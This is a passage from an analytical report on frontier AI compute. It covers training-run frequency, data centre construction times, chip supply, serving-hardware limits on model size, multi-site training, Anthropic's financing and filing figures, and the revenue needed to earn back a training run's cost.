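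The same calculation can be done in chip-hours. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. If half of these chips are used for research, and final training runs take up a tenth of the research chips' time, OpenAI has about 745 million H100-hours a year for final runs. That is enough for three runs the size of Grok 4's, or one run three times as large.

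Runs become rarer only if C grows faster than s × B. OpenAI's projected research compute spending for 2025 was about 1.8 times its 2024 figure. Suppose a developer's budget keeps growing at that rate, the cost of a run grows 2.4-fold a year and s stays the same. N then falls by a quarter each year, because 1.8 ÷ 2.4 = 0.75. If the gap between runs starts at 12 months, it grows to 16 months after one year, 21 after two and 28 after three. Runs also get larger. If compute per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, compute per run grows 3.6-fold a year, and the increase from one run to the next rises from 3.6-fold to about 20-fold over the same three years.

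The result reverses if the budget grows faster. If spending triples each year while the cost of a run grows 2.4-fold, N rises by a quarter annually. After three years the gap between runs has shrunk from 12 months to about 6, and each model uses less than twice the compute of the one before. According to You, total compute spending has grown threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. The table shows the change in N over one year at three rates of cost growth: the twofold rise in the public record since 2023, and the two estimates of the longer trend.

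| Yearly growth in research budget | Run cost up 2.0 times | Run cost up 2.4 times | Run cost up 3.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 3 times | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.86 |
| 4 times | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.14 |

The budget growth rates are uncertain. The 1.8-fold figure falls to about 1.3-fold if OpenAI was writing off part of its 2024 research compute over four years instead of two. The threefold and fourfold rates include the cost of serving users, and research spending may be growing more slowly.

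The identity also does not explain what causes the gap between runs, because developers choose C. A company whose budget doubles can double the cost of its runs, double their number or do some of each. If its run costs and budget grow at about the same rate, the most likely explanation is that it sizes its runs to fit the budget. Rising costs would lengthen the gap between runs if a developer believed that only a much larger model was worth training and its budget could not keep up with the cost.

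Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used similar arithmetic for the whole industry. They projected the world's total AI computing, assigned part of it to training models that developers release, and divided that part among runs of different sizes. They assumed that the largest run of the year gets between 5 and 50 per cent of the training total, so at most two developers could train a model that large if the share is 50 per cent, and at most 20 if it is 5 per cent. Their median forecast is that developers will release 14 to 16 models each year from 2025 to 2028 that are trained with at least a tenth as much computing as the largest run. The number stays nearly constant largely because Kumar and Manning set the size of the largest run as a share of the total, so the largest run grows with the total and the number of runs near it stays about the same. The forecast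 is therefore weak evidence that rising costs will leave the number of large runs unchanged.

### What could change the share for final runs

Kumar and Manning assume that 40 per cent of all AI computing goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the two years after that. At OpenAI, the share was about 7 per cent of compute spending in 2024. If the true share is that low, a developer could train more or larger models by moving money out of any experiments it can do without.

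The value of s depends heavily on how large the experiments have to be. Developers test a new method on small models first, then on larger ones, because a method that works at a small scale may fail at a big one. Ten tests at a tenth of full size cost as much as the final run. If researchers can trust results from small models, they can skip many of the larger tests and s can rise.

OpenAI's experience in 2025 suggests that large tests do hold developers back. According to Epoch AI, applying its new reinforcement learning methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments than the company had time or computing power for. Each test on a bigger model costs more, partly because the model must work through many practice problems. OpenAI instead used the methods on a smaller model, which became GPT-5. Its research budget rose and the cost of its main final run probably fell,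 so s may well have fallen along with C. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors at the time and might have chosen differently with another six months.

Denain and Wu point out that companies that trail the frontier can spend less on experiments by reading the leaders' papers or training on their models' answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models.

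AI systems that do research are a newer source of demand for the same chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, assumes that a leading company puts 35 per cent of its computing into research experiments, 20 per cent into synthetic data, and a smaller share into training runs. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Growth that fast cannot last long, but agents that design and launch experiments could use a lot of computing that might otherwise go to final runs.

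A developer can also raise s for a short time. If it makes one 100-day run a year and uses 10 per cent of the year's research compute on it, the run occupies a little over a third of its research chips while it lasts. Stopping everything else for those 100 days could make the run nearly three times as large on the same budget, as long as fast enough links connect all the chips, but the developer would lose more than three months of experiments for the next generation of models.

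## How construction and chip supply set the pace of larger runs

A developer that already trains on all its connected chips needs more chips to train a much larger model, and someone first has to build the data centre, the power supply and sometimes the chip factory. Edelman and Ho (2025), writing for Epoch AI, argue that larger projects take longer to build, and that these lengthening delays will soon slow the growth of AI computing.

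### Why investors build in stages

Nobody knows how much a model trained with a thousand times more compute would earn. The second phase of Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, and Edelman and Ho expect a thousandfold increase in compute to cost at least a thousand times as much. The economic model GATE implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI today, which Edelman and Ho call dubious. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho think investors will instead multiply capacity by about ten, then wait to see how much revenue the resulting models earn before deciding on the next tenfold increase.

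How long each stage lasts depends on the lead time, which Edelman and Ho estimate from the main obstacle at each scale.

| Main obstacle | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
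| Re-equipping an existing chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The factory estimates are based on the time it takes to get equipment and permits. Most of the equipment comes from the Dutch company ASML, which takes 12 to 18 months to deliver it, and the factory then needs time to install it and reduce the share of faulty chips. A new factory takes about three years to build, and planning and permits can add several more. Edelman and Ho think developers will need new factories once they invest about $300 billion, which would buy tens or hundreds of millions of chips. By comparison, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, made one to two million H100s in 2024. Across the table, lead times rise by roughly a year for each tenfold increase in investment.

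### How one year per tenfold becomes five years

Edelman and Ho apply this to OpenAI, which they thought had more than $15 billion worth of compute in September 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. They estimate that longer lead times would delay it until around 2035.

The rule of one year per tenfold increase gives a five-year delay only if the delays add up from one stage to the next. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold increases, so the rule alone would make the last project take only 1.8 years longer than a project today. Edelman and Ho say that the delays "accumulate" but do not show the sum. A simple model comes close to their answer.

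Let n be the number of years that the growth would have taken on the old trend. By that point the stock of compute has grown 2.2^n times, and lead times have lengthened by n × log₁₀(2.2), or 0.34n years. If every further round of growth has to wait out this extra time, a round that used to take one year takes 1 + 0.34n years. Adding up the rounds gives the total time t:

t = n + 0.17n²

A 67-fold increase takes 5.3 years on the old trend. That makes t 5.3 + 4.9 = 10.2 years, or from September 2025 to late 2035. By then the stock would be growing only 1.3-fold a year.

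The model assumes that investors start each round only after the previous one has paid off. If companies order the next site while still building the current one, the waits overlap and the delay is only the extra lead time of the last project. The result also depends on how fast lead times rise. In one passage, Edelman and Ho estimate that they rise by eight months, rather than a year, for each tenfold increase in investment, and they consider four months plausible.

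| Extra lead time per tenfold | Delay if the waits add up | Delay if projects overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 8 months | 3.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 4 months | 1.6 years | 0.6 years |

The formula's result also depends on the starting figure. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At $38 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would cost about $70 billion to build. The $15 billion figure may leave out buildings and power equipment, or it may be too low. Starting from $70 billion at the end of 2025, the same formula reaches a trillion dollars in early 2031, even with the waits added up.

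So far, companies have mostly started new data centres before finishing earlier ones. OpenAI's largest site is in Abilene, Texas, and is part of its Stargate building programme. Epoch AI's records for seven other Stargate sites begin between June 2025 and January 2026, when at most two of Abilene's eight buildings were running. Epoch AI generally lists a planned site only once construction has begun. OpenAI also expected to triple its compute spending in 2026, well above the 2.2-fold trend. Companies do change their plans, though. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts and moved the capacity to other locations. Microsoft took over an adjacent 900-megawatt site.

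Edelman and Ho note several limits to their argument. It applies to a developer's whole stock of compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share. Investors may not need to wait for sales if better tests can predict a model's economic value. Builders can also work faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, and a government could pay to speed up construction. On the other hand, they left out some possible bottlenecks, such as training enough skilled workers. They are confident that lead times will slow growth, but much less sure by how much.

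### How long the largest sites took to build

Epoch AI tracks construction using satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures a site by its IT power, the electricity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling and other losses. At New Carlisle, for example, 1.1 gigawatts of total power corresponded to about 910 megawatts of IT power. The table shows construction times for three of the largest sites, measured from the start of land clearing. The figures come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*.

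| Site | Land clearing began | First computing | Capacity in autumn 2026 | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | February 2025 | 239 MW after 8 months | 946 MW, reached after 16 months | $35.8 billion |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | 103 MW after 16 months | 824 MW, reached after 29 months | $31.2 billion |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | 398 MW after 16 months | 1,037 MW, reached after 32 months | $39.3 billion |

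Each site cost slightly more than the $30 billion at the top of Edelman and Ho's band for very large data centres. Two of them took between two and three years, as Edelman and Ho predict for that band, and Colossus 2 took about half as long. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) started next to an existing building and put gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. The full lead times are longer, because a company has to decide to build and look for land before clearing it.

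Meta's Hyperion site is also running ahead of Edelman and Ho's estimate, which put its completion in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after its start. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated in November, projects that Meta will complete it in 2028, with 1,632 megawatts. Sites in Epoch AI's database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

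These dates and sizes are estimates. When only images are available, Epoch AI usually assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. It expects its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, too wide a margin to rank the top sites with confidence. Colossus 2 was the largest in September 2026 at 946 megawatts, New Carlisle passed it in October, and Epoch AI has since put Colossus 2 back in first place.

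### The largest site grows in jumps

Between August 2024 and June 2026, the computing power of the largest single site grew about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. When it varied the data to allow for errors, the rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1. Training runs have also been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Together, these two rates would increase training compute about 4.6-fold a year, which is close to its actual fivefold growth. The computing power used by training runs has therefore grown about as fast as that of the largest sites.

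The record does not rise smoothly. In June, Epoch AI expected that no site would have much more computing power than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, followed by several openings close together:

| Site | Expected date | Computing power, in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | July 2026 | 1.1 million |
| Google's Goodnight | October 2027 | 2.0 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | November 2027 | 3.5 million |
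| Meta's Hyperion | January 2028 | 3.7 million |

In August, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would expand to the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s in early 2027, which would fill part of the pause. The largest site's capacity would still double by January 2028. A developer that waits for one of the new sites might train nothing much larger for over a year and then scale up threefold. Delays are more likely than early finishes, and a delay at one or two sites would lengthen the pause.

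### Chip supply, and why leading developers can outgrow it

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is weak, and any slowdown could be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia recently began shipping its new Rubin chips but had not recorded any sales of them by July. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of these estimates are accurate to within a factor of about 1.5.

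In 2025, AI chip supply was limited by high-bandwidth memory and by advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, rather than by processor production, according to Epoch AI. New chips can abruptly raise the supply of computing power. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were faster, Epoch AI reported in November.

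OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than chip supply has grown because they started with a small share of it. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta probably still leaves the total below half. Much of the rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers and social media recommendation systems.

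A developer can also take over chips that are already running. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Such a deal gives one company much more compute without the wait for construction, but it adds nothing to world supply. It is also evidence against the top row of Edelman and Ho's table, which lists renting as an option only for small amounts of compute. Competition for existing chips raises rental prices, and the cost of renting a chip for an hour rose about 30 per cent in the first part of 2026.

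Developers cannot increase their share of world compute indefinitely. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together hold 20 per cent of world compute and grow fourfold a year while the world total triples. Their share rises by a third each year, doubling in 2.5 years and reaching about 80 per cent within five. If the world total grows only 2.5-fold a year, as new chip sales do, their share grows 1.6-fold a year and reaches 80 per cent in about three years, towards the end of 2028.

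After that, the two companies could keep growing fourfold a year only if total spending on AI chips and data centres more than doubled annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. Otherwise the companies' growth would slow towards that of chip supply. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes five years instead of about three. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop, because better chips would still add to the stock even if spending stayed flat.

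Chip supply limits a developer's total compute well before it limits the size of one run. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, about 5 per cent of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. For a single run, the harder problem is getting enough chips into one place, or linking chips in different places well enough that they work as one cluster.

### Why model size might jump with each new rack

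Vladimir Nesov, an analyst who writes about AI hardware, argues that model sizes will rise in steps because of the memory in the machines that run them. He bases his estimates on chip specifications, rumours and a long chain of assumptions.

A chip keeps the model's weights in high-bandwidth memory and has to read through them to generate text. Links within a rack are fast enough for its chips to work as one machine, but links between racks are slower. A model too large for one rack can run as a pipeline across several, with each user's request passing through them in turn. Each extra rack adds delay, so the size and speed of the memory limit how large a model can be and still answer quickly.

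Nesov assumes that half the memory holds weights and the other half holds notes on the conversations in progress. If a chip takes time r to read its whole memory, one pass through N racks takes

N × r/2 + r/2 = r(N + 1) ÷ 2

The first term is the time to read the weights in all the racks, and the second is the time to read one user's notes, which are spread across the racks. Nesov sets a target of 80 tokens a second and assumes the model produces three tokens per pass, so each pass can take at most 37.5 milliseconds. On Nvidia's GB200 racks, r is 24 milliseconds, which allows two racks. Each rack has about 14 terabytes of memory, and at half a byte per weight, two racks can hold a model of about 27 trillion weights. The older H100 servers could hold only about 1.3 trillion. The switch to racks raised the maximum model size about twentyfold in one hardware generation.

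The table compares that ceiling with the size of model that Nesov thinks developers would choose, given the compute they could spend on pretraining.

| Year of model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Preferred size (trillion weights) | Largest size the hardware can serve (trillion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 2 × 10^26 | 4.2 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| 2025 | 6 × 10^26 | 7.2 | 27 |
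| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 10 | 20 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10^27 | 30 | 83 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 240 | 442 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10^28 | 650 | 1,700 |
| 2030 | 1 × 10^29 | 790 | 2,900 |

In these estimates, hardware held back model size most in 2024, when developers had the compute for models three or four times larger than they could serve quickly. The next big jump comes in 2028, when Nesov expects Kyber, a much larger Nvidia rack, to be in use in large numbers, and it would come later if Kyber is delayed. Model size then rises eightfold on only about three times the compute, because he assumes developers will use the extra memory for sparser models. A sparse model uses only a small part of its weights for each token, one in eight in his 2027 model and one in thirty in his 2028 model. He thinks this roughly doubles the value of the training compute, so the eightfold jump in size overstates the improvement.

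Epoch AI's site data broadly support the compute column. Abilene's chips can perform about 2 × 10^21 operations a second. Under Nesov's assumptions of 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, the whole site could perform 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which matches his 2027 figure. This count uses 8-bit arithmetic. The Grok 4 calculation used 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is half as fast, so a run of the same length looks twice as large here. Hyperion could deliver the 2028 figure if Meta used all of it for one run, but it is not due until January 2028. New Carlisle could deliver only about half the 2028 figure, even after its next expansion in March 2028, so Anthropic would have to link sites, train for about six months or find a larger site.

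The model sizes are much harder to check, because the leading American developers do not publish them. GPT-4.5 seems to fit the argument. Nesov thinks it had about seven trillion weights and could have generated at most 44 tokens a second on the servers available at its release. OpenAI then built GPT-5 on a smaller model. But Epoch AI attributes that choice to the burden of reinforcement learning experiments, which would have favoured a smaller model on any hardware. The two explanations may overlap, since a model that generates text slowly also works through practice problems slowly.

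The size limit is also less strict than the table suggests. DeepSeek spreads the parts of its V3 model across many servers without arranging them in a simple pipeline, although Nesov doubts that this will work well for the largest models. A developer can also accept slower answers, charge more, or use a huge model mainly to train smaller ones. Google links its TPUs into much larger groups than an Nvidia rack, and Anthropic runs many of its models on TPUs and Amazon's chips. Any jumps that hardware does cause may therefore come in different years for different developers.

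### Sites open one building at a time

Large data centres can be used long before they are finished. OpenAI's capacity at Abilene rose from 103 megawatts in September 2025 to 206 in December, 412 in May 2026, 618 in September and 824 in November. Each increase at most doubled capacity, and the increases came two to five months apart. Colossus 2's capacity roughly doubled twice in eight months. A developer that trained a new model after each expansion could make each run about 1.3 to 2 times as large as the last, a far smaller step than the hundredfold increase between whole-number versions of GPT.

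Gaps between expansions get longer when a builder finishes one phase and has to start another. Four groups of buildings opened at New Carlisle between June 2025 and October 2026, but Epoch AI does not expect the next until March 2028. Meanwhile, Anthropic can get more compute elsewhere, but that compute may not suit a single larger run.

A developer with a large site may also not use all of it for one model. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding software company Cursor. Buildings on one campus may lack links fast enough to form a single cluster. Gradual construction lets a developer increase the size of its training runs in small steps, but the developer might instead use each new building for customers or experiments and save its next large pretraining run for the finished site.

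### Training across several sites

Linking sites would let a developer train a larger model without waiting for one enormous campus to be built. In the usual method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data. After every batch, the sites exchange their updates, which are about as large as the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion weights) this way would take 5,000 years over ordinary home connections.

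Newer methods let each site train on its own for many steps before it sends the others the net change in its copy of the model. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes one such method. According to a summary in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), researchers used it to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The method needed 236 times less bandwidth than constant synchronisation, and the model did as well on standard language tests as one trained in a single data centre. If a site failed, the run lost only that site's work since the last exchange. Sites could also use different generations of chips and train at different speeds.

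The test model had 12 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model. At two bytes per weight, sending it a full update takes about 38 seconds over a 5-gigabit-per-second link. For a model of 10 trillion weights, Nesov's estimate for 2026, it would take nearly nine hours. Developers would need much faster links, smaller updates or both, and the good results at 12 billion weights may not carry over to a model that large.

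Some companies have faster private networks. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, keeping them in sync throughout, although some may have been on the same campus. In June 2026, Epoch AI wrote that clusters spanning several campuses were still uncommon and had worked only below frontier scale. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlined a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites but predicted that developers would build multi-gigawatt campuses first.

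Chinese developers may have more reason to link sites. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across data centres than pretraining, because the sites that generate practice answers need a fresh copy of the weights only occasionally and send back mostly text. A developer could use scattered data centres to post-train its current base model while it waits for a site large enough to pretrain the next one. Slow construction would then lengthen the gap between generations of base models without making releases less frequent.

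## Who pays for the computing, and when a run earns back its cost

In November 2025 Anthropic announced a plan to spend $50 billion on chips and data centres in the United States, about ten times its total revenue from 2023 to 2025. Lenders provided nearly all the money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines the loans and concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to slow the growth of frontier compute in the near term.

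### How lenders paid for Anthropic's chips

Investors financed Anthropic's chips separately from the buildings for them. For the chips, funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, along with Blackstone and global banks, committed to lend $34.5 billion to a company that exists only for this deal. The company buys Google TPU systems that draw more than a gigawatt and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt, and if they stop, the lenders have a claim on the hardware.

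Anthropic has too short a history for lenders to know how it would cope with a bad year, so Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, guarantees $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the hardware sold, and it then covers what the guaranteed lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion have no guarantee and are repaid last.

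Separate project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power. Fluidstack, a data centre operator, will rent them and supply the space to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. In return for its backing at Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, Google received the right to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf.

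| Loan | Amount | Interest rate | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, senior notes A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Broadcom |
| Chips, senior notes A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Broadcom |
| Chips, junior notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | None |
| Lake Mariner data centre | $3.2 billion | 7.75% | Google, in part |

Lenders without a guarantee charged 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. Epoch AI treats this difference as the most that Broadcom's guarantee could be worth, because the A2 lenders are also repaid first. On $24 billion, it comes to $660 million a year. The lease itself would cost Anthropic much more, roughly $8 billion a year if it repaid the whole $34.5 billion in equal yearly instalments at about 6 per cent interest. The guarantee probably affects how much investors will lend more than what they charge. They lent $4.5 billion without a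 guarantee, and nobody knows whether they would have lent another $30 billion on the same terms.

Much of this financing was arranged early in 2026, before most of Anthropic's recent growth, so Epoch AI considers it a good test of investors' willingness to invest. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip loan as the first deal on a platform meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic, OpenAI and others by 2028.

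This is a favourable case, though. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, and Google and Broadcom, both rich suppliers, stood to gain from each TPU it installed. Deals that lenders turned down are not made public. The hardware only began to arrive in August, so lenders have not yet seen how the arrangement holds up when a developer has a poor year. It is also unclear what they would offer a developer without the backing of such suppliers.

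### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. A company must publish its finances before such a sale, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, gave outsiders their first detailed view of a leading AI developer's accounts. An amended version a week later added third-quarter figures, which Rijo (2026) sets out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

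| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.7 billion loss |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $1.0 billion profit |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | Nearly $10 billion | $0.6 billion loss |

The first row is the half-year total minus the second quarter, and the compute figure in the last row comes from Josh You. Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to $5 billion spent on compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its multi-year contracts, and to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

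Over a longer period, compute has become much easier for Anthropic to afford. It spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing (Parekh 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing 2026) estimates that less than a third of the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Research therefore takes a little more than the 60 per cent assumed earlier, so Anthropic may be spending slightly more on final runs than estimated there.

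Anthropic also held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Parekh, and its share sale raised another $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports. The total is about $213 billion, before any spending since June. A $10 billion run would use about a twentieth of it. The total would also cover the $113 billion cluster needed for a 100-day run of that size, if Anthropic had no other bills.

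By the time of the amended filing, according to Rijo, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Press reports gave different totals, from about $540 billion upwards, because they counted different layers of the same contracts. The growth in these commitments is clearer than their total. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, fixed purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion, and leases that had not yet started rose from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion.

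Anthropic's filing covers the risks of training new models more than the dates. Anthropic says that developing and training frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", as quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. It also warns that its suppliers are its competitors and could put their own needs first. In the amended version, it adds that it may "imminently" meet the definition of AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy, which would bring further safety rules into force. According to a summary that ChatGPT wrote, published by Hetzscholdt (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*, Anthropic delayed pretraining one frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights against theft, and may delay or abandon models for safety reasons. If the summary is right, some of the gap between model generations is due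 to security and safety rather than cost.

### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI has not yet published accounts of this kind. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts its revenue at a yearly rate of more than $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. The rate was about $21 billion at the start of 2026, so OpenAI's revenue for the whole year will probably fall short of the roughly $50 billion it has committed to compute. Unlike Anthropic in its better quarters, OpenAI needs investors to cover the difference. As with compute, the two companies' figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies and OpenAI counts only its own share.

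SpaceX, which bought xAI and its data centres, has more computing than it can use and sells the surplus to Anthropic, a direct competitor. It raised $75 billion when it sold shares to the public in June 2026. *Meet the father of Claude*, published on the investment website inter.capital, reports that SpaceX's filing shows Anthropic's contract for the Colossus sites running until May 2029. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice, which is less time than a 100-day training run takes. Forlini reports that by October further deals had brought the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029.

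### The payback calculation

A model earns back its training cost once the gross profit from selling access to it equals that cost. Gross margin, m, is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. If a run costs C and the model brings in revenue R over its commercial life, it breaks even when

m × R = C, so R = C ÷ m

If the model sells for L months, the revenue it needs each month is C ÷ (m × L).

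*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic had first-half revenue of $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion serving customers, a gross margin of 85 per cent. At that margin, a $10 billion training run needs $11.8 billion in revenue ($10 billion ÷ 0.85) to earn back its cost, or $980 million a month over 12 months. Anthropic took in about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026.

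The final training run is only part of the cost of making a model. If final runs keep the 10 to 23 per cent share of research compute that Denain and Wu found, a lab that spends $10 billion on a final run will spend $43 billion to $100 billion on research compute in total, and revenue from the model has to cover all of it.

| Commercial life | Monthly revenue needed: run only ($10 billion) | Run is 23% of research ($43 billion) | Run is 10% of research ($100 billion) |
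|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $2.0 billion | $8.5 billion | $19.6 billion |
| 12 months | $1.0 billion | $4.3 billion | $9.8 billion |
| 24 months | $0.5 billion | $2.1 billion | $4.9 billion |

In the middle column, Anthropic at its present size could just about pay for such a model by selling it for a year. In the right-hand column, that would take two years. How long the model must stay on sale therefore depends less on the price of the run than on whether experiments have to grow with it.

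Several things would raise these figures. The 85 per cent margin comes from a period when customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply. If Anthropic had to halve its prices while its costs stayed the same, the margin would fall to 70 per cent and the revenue needed for a $10 billion run would rise to $14.3 billion, which would mean selling 2.4 times as much. If one run in five produced a model that the developer never sold, each successful run would need $14.7 billion at the original margin to cover the failures as well. Interest would add less. A developer that paid for a run a year before the sales came in, borrowing at the 8.5 per cent that Anthropic's unguaranteed lenders charge, would need $12.8 billion.

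### What a short commercial life does

The calculation so far credits the new model with all of its revenue, but customers of the old model would have paid much of that money anyway. The decision to train should depend on the extra revenue. Suppose a developer earns revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, about $34 billion every six months, and any new model will stay competitive for only six months. A $10 billion run needs $11.8 billion of extra revenue to earn back its cost, so it pays for itself if the developer's revenue over that time would otherwise be at least 35 per cent lower. For a $500 million run the figure is under 2 per cent.

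At $500 million, a developer of this size takes little risk by training again, even for a small gain in sales. At $10 billion, it needs to believe that a large share of its customers would leave without a new model, or that many more would come with one. Otherwise, it has reason to wait and train less often, provided its current model keeps its customers. It may lose them if rivals release better models. The next section uses the record of launches to give some idea of how long a lead lasts.

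There is a little evidence on what happens to sales when a model falls behind. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, then grew by 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to a period when its models compared less well with OpenAI's, though he also mentions customers' concerns about data retention and claims of a seasonal dip. Revenue still grew strongly, far from falling by a third, but the market was expanding so fast that a loss of share would have been hard to see.

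When models have short commercial lives, reusing the base model is cheaper than pretraining a new one. Suppose a $10 billion base model stays competitive for six months, and each $1 billion of further post-training adds another six. Two such updates bring the total cost to $12 billion over 18 months, which would take $780 million of revenue a month to recover at Anthropic's margin. Pretraining a new model every six months would require nearly $2 billion a month. The $1 billion is an assumption, and the savings shrink as reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of the cost, or if each update adds less than the one before. DeepSeek's updates to V3 followed roughly this pattern on a much smaller budget.

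Revenue growth can also remove the problem. If run costs grew 3.5-fold a year, they would reach $10 billion in about 2.4 years. If revenue only doubled each year over that period, the developer would be earning about $180 billion every six months, and a $10 billion run would earn back its cost if it protected 6.6 per cent of that. If revenue grew as fast as run costs, the share a run must protect would stay at today's level, and there would be no financial reason for generations to become rarer.

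### Why leased chips do not sit idle

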